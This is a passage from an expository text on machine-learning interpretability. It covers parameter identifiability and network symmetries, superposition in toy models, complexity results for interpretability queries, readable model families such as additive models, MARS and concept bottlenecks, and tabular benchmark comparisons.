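Both problems can occur together. Suppose every old person and no young person gets the vaccine, so the columns for age and vaccination are identical. If 15% of the old and 4% of the young catch flu, the 11-point difference could be split into −3 for vaccination and +14 for age, or +11 for vaccination and 0 for age. More records of the same kind could not show which split is correct.

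### Rescaling and reordering a network

In a neural network, the parameters can remain open even if somebody knows the output for every possible input. Here is a sharper version of the two-unit fever network:

y = ReLU(10x − 379.5) − ReLU(10x − 380.5).

Its output is 0 up to 37.95 degrees, climbs to 1 at 38.05 and stays there. The next network has different parameters but gives exactly the same output at every temperature:

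y = ¼·ReLU(40x − 1518) − ¼·ReLU(40x − 1522).

This works because ReLU(4z) = 4·ReLU(z). In general, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Each hidden unit can have its own multiplier. The order of the units in a layer makes no difference either, as long as each unit keeps its own weights. A layer of a thousand units has 1000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits.

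Mathematicians have asked whether networks have any other freedom of this kind. Many older networks used tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, in place of ReLU. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that reordering and sign reversal are the only freedoms in a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units. Fefferman and Markel's *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1994) extends this result to networks with more layers, under some conditions. One condition excludes networks in which two units have identical incoming weights and biases, because the output then depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, as with the duplicated temperature column. Others exclude weights of zero and certain pairs of weights in a simple ratio,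 such as 1 to 2. Random weights almost never break these conditions, but simple numbers chosen by hand often do. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) likewise summarises the earlier literature as suggesting that a network's behaviour fixes its weights, up to symmetries and given "genericity conditions".

*Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) considers ReLU architectures whose layers never get wider towards the output and whose hidden layers have at least two units. It proves that each such architecture includes at least one network whose function determines its weights up to rescaling and reordering, ignoring some degenerate alternatives. The proof uses folds, the places where a network's output changes slope. If the inputs are temperature and pulse, each first-layer unit switches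 on along a straight line on a chart of the two, and the output has a fold along that line. A second-layer unit's fold bends where it crosses a first-layer fold. Phuong and Lampert construct a network with enough of these crossings for a mathematician to tell which folds belong to which layer and then work backwards to the weights.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that networks with equivalents beyond those produced by rescaling and reordering are common enough for random weights to have a real chance of producing one. When a network has no such additional equivalents, its weights can often be recovered up to rescaling and reordering.

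The fever network widens from one input to two units, so Phuong and Lampert's theorem does not cover it, and it does have an additional equivalent:

y = 1 + ReLU(379.5 − 10x) − ReLU(380.5 − 10x).

Both units are active for patients with a clear fever in the original network, and for patients without a fever in this one. No positive multiplier turns one network into the other. A researcher who recorded when the units were active would correctly call them fever detectors in the original network and health detectors in this one.

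*Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that the amount of freedom also varies with the weights. The fever network has seven parameters, counting the constant added at the end. Two of the seven only rescale the units, which leaves five independent ways to change the curve. But if one unit's fold moves to 50 degrees, so that the unit is active only above that temperature, it returns zero for every living patient. Small changes to that unit's three parameters then have no effect on the curve for patients, and only three independent ways to change it remain.

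None of this makes the weights meaningless. The rule x ≥ 38 is the same as 2x ≥ 76, and nobody concludes that fever cut-offs are arbitrary. People can deal with the freedom by agreeing on a convention, as they do with units of length. If every incoming weight in the fever network has to be 1, the network becomes

y = 10·ReLU(x − 37.95) − 10·ReLU(x − 38.05).

The biases now show the temperatures at which the ramp starts and ends, and the 10 is its steepness per degree. Every equivalent network with two hidden units, including the one with the health detectors, has its folds at these two temperatures. Similarly, *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) aims to identify a class of equivalent parameter settings instead of a single one, and *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) looks for a description that is the same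 for the whole class. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) applies the idea to comparing networks, which requires normalising their parameters first.

Identifiability doesn't give a parameter a meaning, though. The cut-off of 0.62 on "feature 17" is identifiable, but the clinic still doesn't know what it stands for.

### Three findings in two numbers

Some layers have far more freedom than this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses layers that pass on a list of numbers without applying a function such as ReLU to each one. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model, are an example. Multiplying such a list by an invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the next layer's weights leaves the model's output the same, although every number in the list may change.

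Elhage and colleagues therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers in these lists, rather than expecting each number to have its own meaning. They suppose that each direction represents a feature, or property of the input, though they admit that they have no fully satisfactory definition of a feature. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as features, every feature can have a direction at right angles to the others. They studied the case where there are more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, and called this overlap superposition.

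Suppose a network must pass on three findings about a patient, namely rash, stiff neck and jaundice, using only two numbers. Each finding is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a table of weights W compresses the findings x into a shorter list h, and the same table turned on its side (Wᵀ) tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

One way to fit three features into two dimensions is to space their directions 120 degrees apart and set the biases b to zero. The weights are then as follows.

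| | Rash | Stiff neck | Jaundice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number in h | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second number in h | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Working through the possible patients shows what the overlap costs.

| Findings present | h | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Rash and stiff neck | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

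A single finding is recovered exactly, because the ReLU sets the unwanted −0.5s to zero. Two findings present together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out.

How well this works depends on how rare the findings are. If each one occurs independently in 1% of patients, only about 3 patients in 10,000 have more than one, and the squared error, summed over the three findings, averages about 0.00015. A network that passed on two findings exactly and always output the average for the third would have an error of 0.0099, about 65 times as large. But if each finding occurs in half of all patients, the error is 0.56 with all three findings kept and 0.25 with one dropped, so dropping one is better.

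Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this form on artificial features and found the same dependence on rarity. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were usually present stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored the top four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. They also found triangles. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. These are tiny networks with invented data, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

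Even so, the example shows how a weight can mislead a reader. The −0.5 under "stiff neck" is there because three directions have to share a plane, but a reader could take it as evidence that a stiff neck counts against a rash. Turning all three spokes by 30 degrees would change every number in the table of weights and leave every output the same.

Combining the two steps gives nine effective weights, one from each finding to each output. Each finding has a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the other two. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call connections like the −0.5s interference weights, because they arise only from the overlap between features. They discuss two ways to define interference weights. One compares the effective weights with the ideal weights, which here would be 1 from each finding to itself and 0 elsewhere. The other sets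 a weight to zero, which researchers call ablation, and checks whether the model performs worse.

The −0.5s count as interference by both definitions. Removing the one from rash to stiff neck changes nothing for patients with a single finding and improves the output for patients with both. However, nobody can remove just that connection, because the network stores the six numbers in W, not the nine effective weights, and changing any of the six affects several connections.

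Olah and colleagues trained two versions of a larger toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size, so researchers can't ignore interference weights on the basis of size. Testing each connection separately is impractical for large models, because ten million features have a hundred trillion ordered pairs. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat these results like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. A follow-up from Transformer Circuits Thread, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, reports harmful connections of every size in a small language model.

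### How much work an answer takes

Even when every weight has a clear meaning, answering a question about the model may take an impractical amount of computation. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measure this difficulty using complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For a given question, they count one type of model as more interpretable than another if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first type.

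The comparison covers three types of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Free binary decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, and no path tests the same input twice. A perceptron outputs yes if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a network of ReLU units with a threshold at the end.

For example, suppose a perceptron gives 3 points for fever, 2 for a rash, 2 for a stiff neck and 1 for a cough, and refers the patient to hospital at 4 points or more. A patient with fever, a rash and a cough scores 6, so the answer is yes. Barceló and colleagues study four questions, which they call queries:

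- **Minimum change required** asks whether changing at most k inputs can reverse the answer. Here one change is enough, because the patient would score only 3 without the fever.
- **Minimum sufficient reason** asks whether k or fewer of the patient's inputs guarantee the answer, whatever the others are. Fever and a rash do, since they are worth 5 points, but no single input does.
- **Check sufficient reason** asks whether a particular set of inputs guarantees the answer. Fever and a cough do, and a rash and a cough don't.
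- **Count completions** fixes some inputs and asks how many combinations of the others give a yes. If the patient has a fever, seven of the eight combinations do.

These are the complexity classes that Barceló and colleagues found.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
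| Check sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in P, or polynomial time, if a computer can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most experts believe no such method exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. Experts believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which require counting solutions, are harder still.

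The ranking depends partly on the query. Multilayer perceptrons are in the hardest class in every row, though perceptrons share it for counting completions. Perceptrons are better than decision diagrams for finding the smallest sufficient reason, because a computer only has to pick the inputs that contribute most to the answer. In a decision tree, the answers along a patient's path always form a sufficient reason, but finding the smallest one is NP-complete. Decision diagrams are better for counting completions, because a computer can add up the counts from the bottom of the diagram.

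Perceptrons and multilayer networks differ more than the table suggests. A computer can count a perceptron's completions quickly if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the hospital example, and it can approximate the count quickly for any weights. Barceló and colleagues show that for multilayer networks, small whole-number weights don't make the exact count easy and, under standard assumptions, no comparable approximation exists.

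Part of their proof implies that readable parameters don't guarantee quick answers about the whole model. With inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) means "not x", and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) means "x₁ and x₂". Someone could build a network entirely from such units, with weights of 1 and −1, and label each unit with the logical step it performs. Every weight would then have a meaning that a person could state. Counting completions for these networks is still #P-complete, because they can represent any logical formula.

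Barceló and colleagues also compared networks of different depths. Ordinary complexity classes are too coarse for this comparison, because the queries are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Using a finer classification and an unproven but standard type of assumption, they show that finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. The result applies to networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

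All these results describe the worst case as models grow. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are only 1,024 possible patients, and a computer could try them all on any of the three models. The classes would stay the same if somebody replaced "fever" and "rash" with "feature 1" and "feature 2", so they measure the difficulty that comes from size, which Søgaard emphasised, and not from missing meanings. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal notion and common beliefs about interpretability, and don't claim to have found the right definition.

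Their four queries are about individual patients. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to questions about a model's overall logic, such as whether a cough ever affects the answer for anyone, and considers decision trees, linear models and neural networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies the approach to combinations of several models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies it to additive models, whose output is a sum of separate curves for different inputs.

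### Definitions with a user in them

Two frameworks from 2026 try to define interpretability. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each concept applies, and limited capacity for calculation. To be interpretable, a model must use concepts as the user does, produce output that depends only on those concepts, and combine them in ways the user can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement even if every condition is clear.

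Barbiero and colleagues make the first condition precise by considering changes to the input. If the user thinks a change makes an apple larger, the model's score for size must also rise. How much it rises doesn't matter, so a thermometer in Fahrenheit represents the concept of temperature as well as one in Celsius. The fever test meets all three conditions for a doctor because its output depends only on temperature and needs a single comparison.

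The conditions are about concepts and outputs, so they don't require every parameter to be readable. Suppose a network with a million unreadable weights scores photographs of wounds for redness and swelling, and a short rule uses the two scores to classify each wound as infected or not. If the scores always rise and fall with a doctor's judgements, the whole system satisfies the conditions. The doctor can read the rule but has to trust the scores. Barbiero and colleagues argue that models can meet such conditions without losing expressive power, but this doesn't establish whether a particular set of conditions captures what a user needs.

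In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks have the same interpretation, without having to describe what either network does. An interpretation here is a short algorithm that explains how a network performs a task. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. Networks with the same interpretation can differ much more than rescaling and reordering allow, since they can have different weights and even different architectures.

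Their test makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then compares the networks' internal activity. The score is near 1 if a network's activity resembles that of the other network's variants as closely as that of its own. Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

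They also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, do this in different ways. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one. But even when the score is high, they still have to work out what the shared interpretation is.

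A network may also have more than one explanation. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues, who showed that a network's parts can fit several algorithms and that one algorithm can fit several sets of parts. The original identifiability problem therefore applies to explanations too. Two researchers could explain the same network differently, and its behaviour might not show which explanation is right.

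A mathematician can prove that a network's function fixes its weights up to rescaling, or that a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason quickly. A proof about a human reader has to rely on assumptions about that reader, such as a fixed vocabulary or a limit on calculation, and no theorem can show that a particular doctor fits them. For a perceptron with sixty weighted symptoms, finding the minimum change that flips the answer is computationally easy: rank the symptoms by how much they contribute to the answer and change the largest first. Researchers have to observe doctors to find out whether one with ten minutes per patient would think of this method and carry it out correctly.

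## Borderline models and the accuracy of readable ones

Most models in use fall somewhere between the fever test and a deep network. One can place a model by asking whether its inputs and parameters have meanings people can state, and whether changing a parameter has a predictable effect. The answers often differ within a single model.

### From five weights to a picture

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant. Suppose a hospital uses one to predict how many days a patient will stay, based on temperature, age, pulse, white-cell count and the number of other illnesses. If the weight on temperature is 0.8, the model predicts a stay 0.8 days longer for a patient who is one degree warmer but otherwise the same. This holds for every patient and at every temperature, so a doctor who has read the constant and the five weights knows how the whole model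 behaves.

With ten thousand inputs, such as gene activity levels, each weight still has a meaning and a predictable effect. But a doctor who spent ten seconds on each weight would need about 28 hours to read them all and would forget most of them. Statisticians often deal with this by training a sparse model, in which most weights are exactly zero. The lasso, a common method, does this by penalising the total size of the weights. If only twenty genes have nonzero weights, a doctor can read the model, although the weights of closely related genes can still be unstable.

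A linear classifier for images has a different problem. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, it has 784 weights, one for the brightness of each pixel. Anyone can predict how changing one weight alters the score, but the pixel in row 14, column 9 has little meaning by itself. The weights make more sense when arranged as a picture. In a classifier that separates ones from zeros, ink in the middle of the image would probably count towards a one, and ink in a ring around the middle towards a zero. But the weights still describe places rather than shapes, so if someone writes a zero a little too far to the left, its right-hand edge lands in the middle, where ink counts towards a one.

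### Trees, forests and stored patients

A small decision tree for the hospital might predict one day for patients below 38 degrees, three for warmer patients under 70, and eight for warmer patients aged 70 or over. Its cut-offs are as readable as θ in the fever test. To train such a tree, a computer tries every possible cut-off for every input and keeps the split with the smallest error when each side predicts its own average. It repeats this within each side, then removes splits that add too little accuracy to justify the extra size.

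A doctor can follow one patient through a very large decision tree but, as Lipton noted, can't take in the whole tree. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, adds that a tree with no limit on its growth can fit any finite set of records perfectly. He concludes that trees become less interpretable gradually as they grow, with no particular size at which they stop being readable.

A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the records. A forest of 500 trees with 60 splits each contains 30,000 cut-offs. Raising one temperature cut-off from 38.0 to 38.5 affects only the patients who reach that split with a temperature in that range, and changes one vote in 500. A doctor can predict this effect but can't do much with it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that such additions to the basic tree greatly improve its performance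 and reduce its interpretability, although the underlying mechanism hardly changes.

Nearest-neighbour models keep the training records instead of fitting cut-offs, and classify a new patient by a vote among the most similar records. Suppose the fever clinic uses its six patients and lets the nearest three vote. A patient at 37.9 degrees is closest to those at 37.8 (healthy), 38.1 (ill) and 37.3 (healthy), so the result is "healthy". At 38.0, the nearest three are 38.1 (ill), 37.8 (healthy) and 38.6 (ill), so the result is "ill". The switch comes at 37.95, halfway between 37.3 and 38.6. The model therefore gives the same results as a fever test with θ = 37.95, although it does not store that number.

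The stored temperatures serve as the parameters here. Each has an obvious meaning, but its effect is less obvious. For example, deleting the healthy patient at 37.3 would lower the switching point to 37.75, halfway between 36.9 and 38.6. With more than one input, someone also has to decide how to measure similarity, such as how many heartbeats a minute are equivalent to one degree.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) treats nearest neighbours as the standard case of a model that people can explain by pointing to examples. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, answer the objection that this explains only one prediction at a time. They argue that the stored cases fully determine every prediction, so a person could in principle understand the whole model by examining them. A person could do this with six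 patients, but doing it with a million records is no more practical than reading a million-question tree. The similarity measure can also be opaque. ModernNCA, for example, uses a neural network to learn which cases count as similar, so a doctor could see the neighbours but not why they count as similar.

### Two kinds of simplicity

Räz asks whether the most readable models have something in common. He considers only what he calls functional interpretability, the understanding of how a trained model's output depends on its inputs, regardless of its internal workings. Linear models and small trees both seem highly interpretable in this sense. But small trees are generally not linear, smooth or even continuous, so none of these properties can be what makes a model interpretable. The only functions in both families are constants, such as a model that predicts four days for everybody.

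He concludes that people understand the two in different ways. They understand a linear model through its formula. Each input contributes separately, and one more degree has the same effect for every patient, so somebody who knows how the model behaves around one patient knows how it behaves around all of them. People understand a tree by seeing how it divides the patients into groups and then looking up the value for each group. Knowing its prediction for warm patients over 70 doesn't help them work out its prediction for cool ones. But a small tree can be readable even when the data have thousands of columns, because a reader can ignore every input that the tree never uses. The same is true of sparse linear models.

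Räz lists four things that affect how interpretable a model is: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregular the effect of a single input can be, and how far inputs interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. He doubts that anyone can combine them into a single score. For instance, counting how many inputs interact at once isn't a reliable way to rank models. People can't easily plot interactions between more than two inputs, but a tree with four levels can make four inputs interact and still be easy to follow, because each step is a yes or no.

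In reply to Krishnan, Räz argues that this variety doesn't make interpretability ill-defined or a poor goal. Mathematicians prove different propositions by different methods, and they can still check whether a given proof works. The analogy is limited because mathematicians have shared standards for checking proofs, whereas Räz bases his judgements about which models people can understand on textbooks and his own analysis, not on tests with readers.

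### Curves that add up

An additive model has a curve for each input where a linear model has a weight, and its prediction is still a sum. Suppose the hospital's prediction starts at one day for everybody and adds the values from two curves.

| Temperature (°C) | 35 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days added | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

| Age | 20 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days added | 0 | 1 | 4 |

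The model predicts a stay of 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 days for a patient aged 50 with a temperature of 39, and 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 days for one aged 80 with the same temperature. If the temperature were 38, both predictions would be two days shorter. The temperature curve also shows that being too cold lengthens a stay, which a single weight could not express. The effect of a degree is no longer constant, since going from 37 to 38 adds one day and going from 39 to 40 adds three. But the effect of temperature still doesn't depend on age, so a doctor can read one curve at a time.

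An interaction term removes this advantage. Suppose fever is especially serious for old people, and the hospital adds another three days for anyone over 70 with a temperature of 39 or above. Going from 38 to 39 still adds two days for the patient aged 50 but now adds five for the patient aged 80. The temperature curve alone shows two days, which is wrong for the older patient.

The same predictions can also come from a different temperature curve. If half the patients are over 70, the software might raise the curve by 1.5 days from 39 degrees upwards, then have the interaction term add 1.5 days for patients over 70 and subtract 1.5 for the others. The predictions don't change, and the interaction now averages zero across ages, which is a sensible convention. But the curve now rises by 3.5 days from 38 to 39 degrees, which is not the effect for any patient. A doctor has to look at the curve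 and the interaction together to read the model correctly. Software usually displays an interaction between two inputs as a heatmap, a grid of colours with one input along each side.

There are several ways to find the curves. Räz describes backfitting, the classic method, which adjusts one curve at a time, holding the others fixed, until the curves stop changing. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) add up many small corrections, each based on one input or a pair of inputs. Interpretable generalised additive neural networks (IGANNs) begin with straight lines and bend them only where straight lines fit the data poorly. *NODE-GAM* (2021) presents another neural version and reports that it is more accurate than other additive models on larger datasets. GAMformer uses a neural network trained in advance to produce all the curves in a single step, and the curves are readable even though the network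 is not.

An EBM's parameters are the heights of the many small steps that make up its curves. A reader learns little from a single height, so people plot these parameters, as they do the weights on pixels. A plotted curve can still mislead, since *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models of similar accuracy, for example ones that predict demand for shared bicycles, can have noticeably different curves.

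Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, relax the linear model in another direction. They use ReLU functions and their mirror images, which statisticians call hinges. A MARS model of hospital stays might be

days = 2 + 1.5·ReLU(T − 38) + 0.05·ReLU(T − 38)·ReLU(A − 70),

where T is temperature and A is age. Each degree above 38 adds 1.5 days, plus another 0.05 days for every year of age above 70. At 40 degrees, the model predicts 5 days for a patient of 60 and 6 days for a patient of 80.

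The fitting algorithm starts with a constant. At each step it adds the pair of hinges that most reduces the error, either alone or multiplied by a term already in the model. After it has finished adding terms, it removes the least useful ones. Grouping the remaining terms by the inputs they contain shows which inputs act alone and which interact, and a reader can plot the terms that have one or two inputs.

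Unlike additive models, MARS does not guarantee that inputs act separately, but its pieces have simpler shapes. It also selects the inputs and interactions that matter, whereas automatic backfitting fits a curve for every input. Räz considers MARS a weak unification of his two kinds of simplicity, because the procedure penalises both extra inputs, as in a sparse linear model, and extra splits, as in a tree. The user must choose the balance between these penalties, and Räz finds no theoretical justification for any particular choice.

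The fever network 10·ReLU(x − 37.95) − 10·ReLU(x − 38.05) has the form of a MARS model. Most hinges in a deep network instead apply to mixtures of inputs or of other units, so they don't bend at a particular temperature or age.

### Networks with readable pieces

Some researchers try to make part of a neural network readable. Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed under that name in 2020, first score an input on concepts that people have chosen, then use only those scores to make a prediction. The wound classifier, with its scores for redness and swelling, works this way. If the final rule is linear, a doctor can read the weight on swelling. If the network scores an obvious swelling too low, the doctor can raise the score and see whether the diagnosis changes.

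The weights that produce the scores remain opaque, and a score can carry more information than its name suggests. If training rewards correct diagnoses as well as correct scores, small differences in the redness score, such as 0.71 instead of 0.72, may encode something about the patient's age. Researchers call this leakage. A doctor who read the weight on redness as the importance of redness would then be partly wrong.

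Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, have a curve on every connection instead of a weight, and each unit adds up its inputs. With one layer, such a network is an additive model. With two layers, it applies curves to sums of other curves, so it can represent interactions. For example, a patient's total drug dose is body weight w times the dose per kilogram d. Since w × d = exp(log w + log d), a network can compute it with two logarithm curves followed by an exponential curve, and someone who recognises the shapes can recover the formula.

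But w × d also equals ¼(w + d)² − ¼(w − d)². A network could learn this version just as well, and a doctor would find it baffling, because it adds kilograms to milligrams per kilogram. Both networks give the same dose for every patient. In larger networks of this type, the sums feed into further sums, so a curve can be readable even if the quantity it applies to has no meaning.

In 2023, researchers at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that converts a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The program could, for example, calculate at each position in a text what fraction of the letters so far are x's. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own place in the network's internal lists of numbers and sets the weights to carry out the program's steps. Someone with the program can tell what the weights are for, which is hard to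 work out from the weights alone. Researchers can check an interpretation of the weights against the program, so they use compiled networks to test methods for interpreting ordinary ones.

Tracr shows that a transformer's architecture doesn't by itself make the weights unreadable. But the compiler doesn't give us a way to build a readable chatbot, because someone would first have to write a program that can hold a conversation.

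| Model | Can a person read the inputs? | Can a person read the parameters? | Can a person predict the effect of changing one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, five inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear, ten thousand inputs | One at a time | One at a time | Yes |
| Linear, on pixels | Only as a picture | Only as a picture | For the score, yes |
| Small tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Very large tree | Yes | One path at a time | For patients who reach that split |
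| Forest of trees | Yes | One cut-off at a time | Yes, but it is tiny |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes, as stored cases | After some calculation |
| Additive | Yes | As curves | Yes, and it is the same whatever the other inputs |
| Additive with interactions | Yes | As curves and heatmaps together | It depends on the other input |
| Concept bottleneck | Only as a picture | Only after the concepts | Only after the concepts |
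| Kolmogorov–Arnold network | Yes, if they have names | As curves, mostly in the first layer | Rarely beyond one layer |
| Compiled transformer | Yes | With the program | With the program |
| Trained deep network | Often | No | Rarely |

### The case that readability costs little

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that simple models often perform about as well as forests, boosted trees and neural networks on tabular data, such as a table with one patient per row and one measurement per column. This holds, she argued, when the columns are meaningful and analysts have prepared them well. Her claim contradicts the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate than an opaque one. She therefore recommended readable models for high-stakes decisions over opaque models with post-hoc explanations, which can misrepresent what the model computes.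 In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her colleagues repeated the claim and added that opaque models make it harder to notice problems in messy data. An analyst who sees a strange curve in a readable model can correct the records, which may improve accuracy more than a better algorithm would.

Rudin also gave a general reason to expect readable models to do well. Real data are limited and noisy, so many different models usually fit them almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In the fever clinic's records, for example, a cut-off of 37.9, a cut-off of 38.0, the three-neighbour vote and the two-unit network all classify the six patients correctly. The effect can occur in larger datasets too. If a model is right about 85% of 1,000 test patients, chance alone typically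 moves that figure by about one percentage point, so a test of that size can't reliably distinguish it from many slightly different models. Rudin argued that when the set of near-best models is large and varied, it probably includes some that people can read.

This argument is only about what is likely. The models in a large set of good ones could all be unreadable if the pattern in the data requires many interactions. Even if a readable one exists, a computer may need a long time to find it. The argument also raises the identifiability problem again for anyone who wants to learn about the world from the parameters. The hospital could trust its model's predictions, and a doctor could read exactly how it makes them, without either of them knowing whether another equally good model would give temperature a different role.

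### What the benchmarks show

Billa and colleagues ran what they describe as the most extensive comparison of readable models so far. They started from a public collection of 450 datasets and removed classification tasks with more than two classes. They also removed synthetic data, because data generated from physics formulas might favour methods that search for formulas. This left 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a quantity, and 79 classification datasets, where it predicts yes or no. They tested nine methods on the first group and seven on the second. They count these as sixteen methods, but four were tested on both groups, so there are twelve different ones.

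The methods include linear models, trees, nearest neighbours, EBMs, IGANNs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula built from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms. Billa and colleagues limited ordinary trees to six levels, because deeper ones would often have hundreds or thousands of nodes. They tuned each method separately on each dataset, which took more than 700,000 training runs.

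On regression, EBMs ranked highest. Symbolic regression, IGANNs and a linear model with added powers and products of the inputs came next, followed by trees, nearest neighbours and plain linear models. When compared directly, the scores of EBMs and symbolic regression did not differ significantly. On classification, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but the others overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues could not establish a ranking. They could not establish one by scoring the predicted probabilities instead of the yes-or-no answers either.

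They also tested the methods on data unlike the training data, for instance by holding back a quarter of the range of the quantity to be predicted. In the hospital example, this would be like training on short and medium stays and testing on long ones. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANNs still ranked highest for regression, while trees and the linear model with powers and products did relatively worse than before.

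A method that searches for the smallest good tree produced much smaller, more readable trees than the ordinary method, with similar accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long. This bears on Rudin's argument because it shows that people can find compact models among the good ones if they are willing to spend more computing time on the search.

The benchmark doesn't include any opaque models, so it can't show whether readable models match their accuracy. It does show that accuracy depends on which readable model is used. Somebody who tried only linear regression on the regression datasets could easily conclude that readability greatly reduces accuracy, when an additive model would often have made up part of the difference.

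*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that compares both kinds of model. The paper started with 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, after removing duplicates, artificial problems and data that did not represent a real prediction task. The leaderboard uses the Elo system from chess, so a method's rating depends on how often it beats other methods on the same data. A random forest with standard settings has 1,000 points, and a method with a 400-point lead over another should win ten times for every loss.

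*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as of October 2026, with 99 entries. The expected wins below follow from the Elo formula. For each dataset, the leaderboard measures how far the best method's error is below the listed method's. The last column gives the average over all datasets.

| Method | Elo | Expected wins against tuned CatBoost | Possible reduction in error |
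|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network, highest rated) | 1,957 | 96% | 4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,389 | – | 17% |
| EBM (additive model), tuned | 1,220 | 28% | 21% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 19% | 23% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 7% | 35% |
| Nearest neighbours, tuned | 888 | 5% | 34% |

Boosted trees are long sequences of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and are about as hard to read as a forest. The EBM does worse than they do on most datasets, but usually not by much. Going by the last column, its error is very roughly 5% larger than CatBoost's, or 10.5 mistakes for every 10 that CatBoost makes. The EBM does better than the tuned random forest. So Rudin's claim holds up fairly well for additive models against the kinds of opaque model that were standard when she made it, but badly for plain linear models and nearest neighbours.

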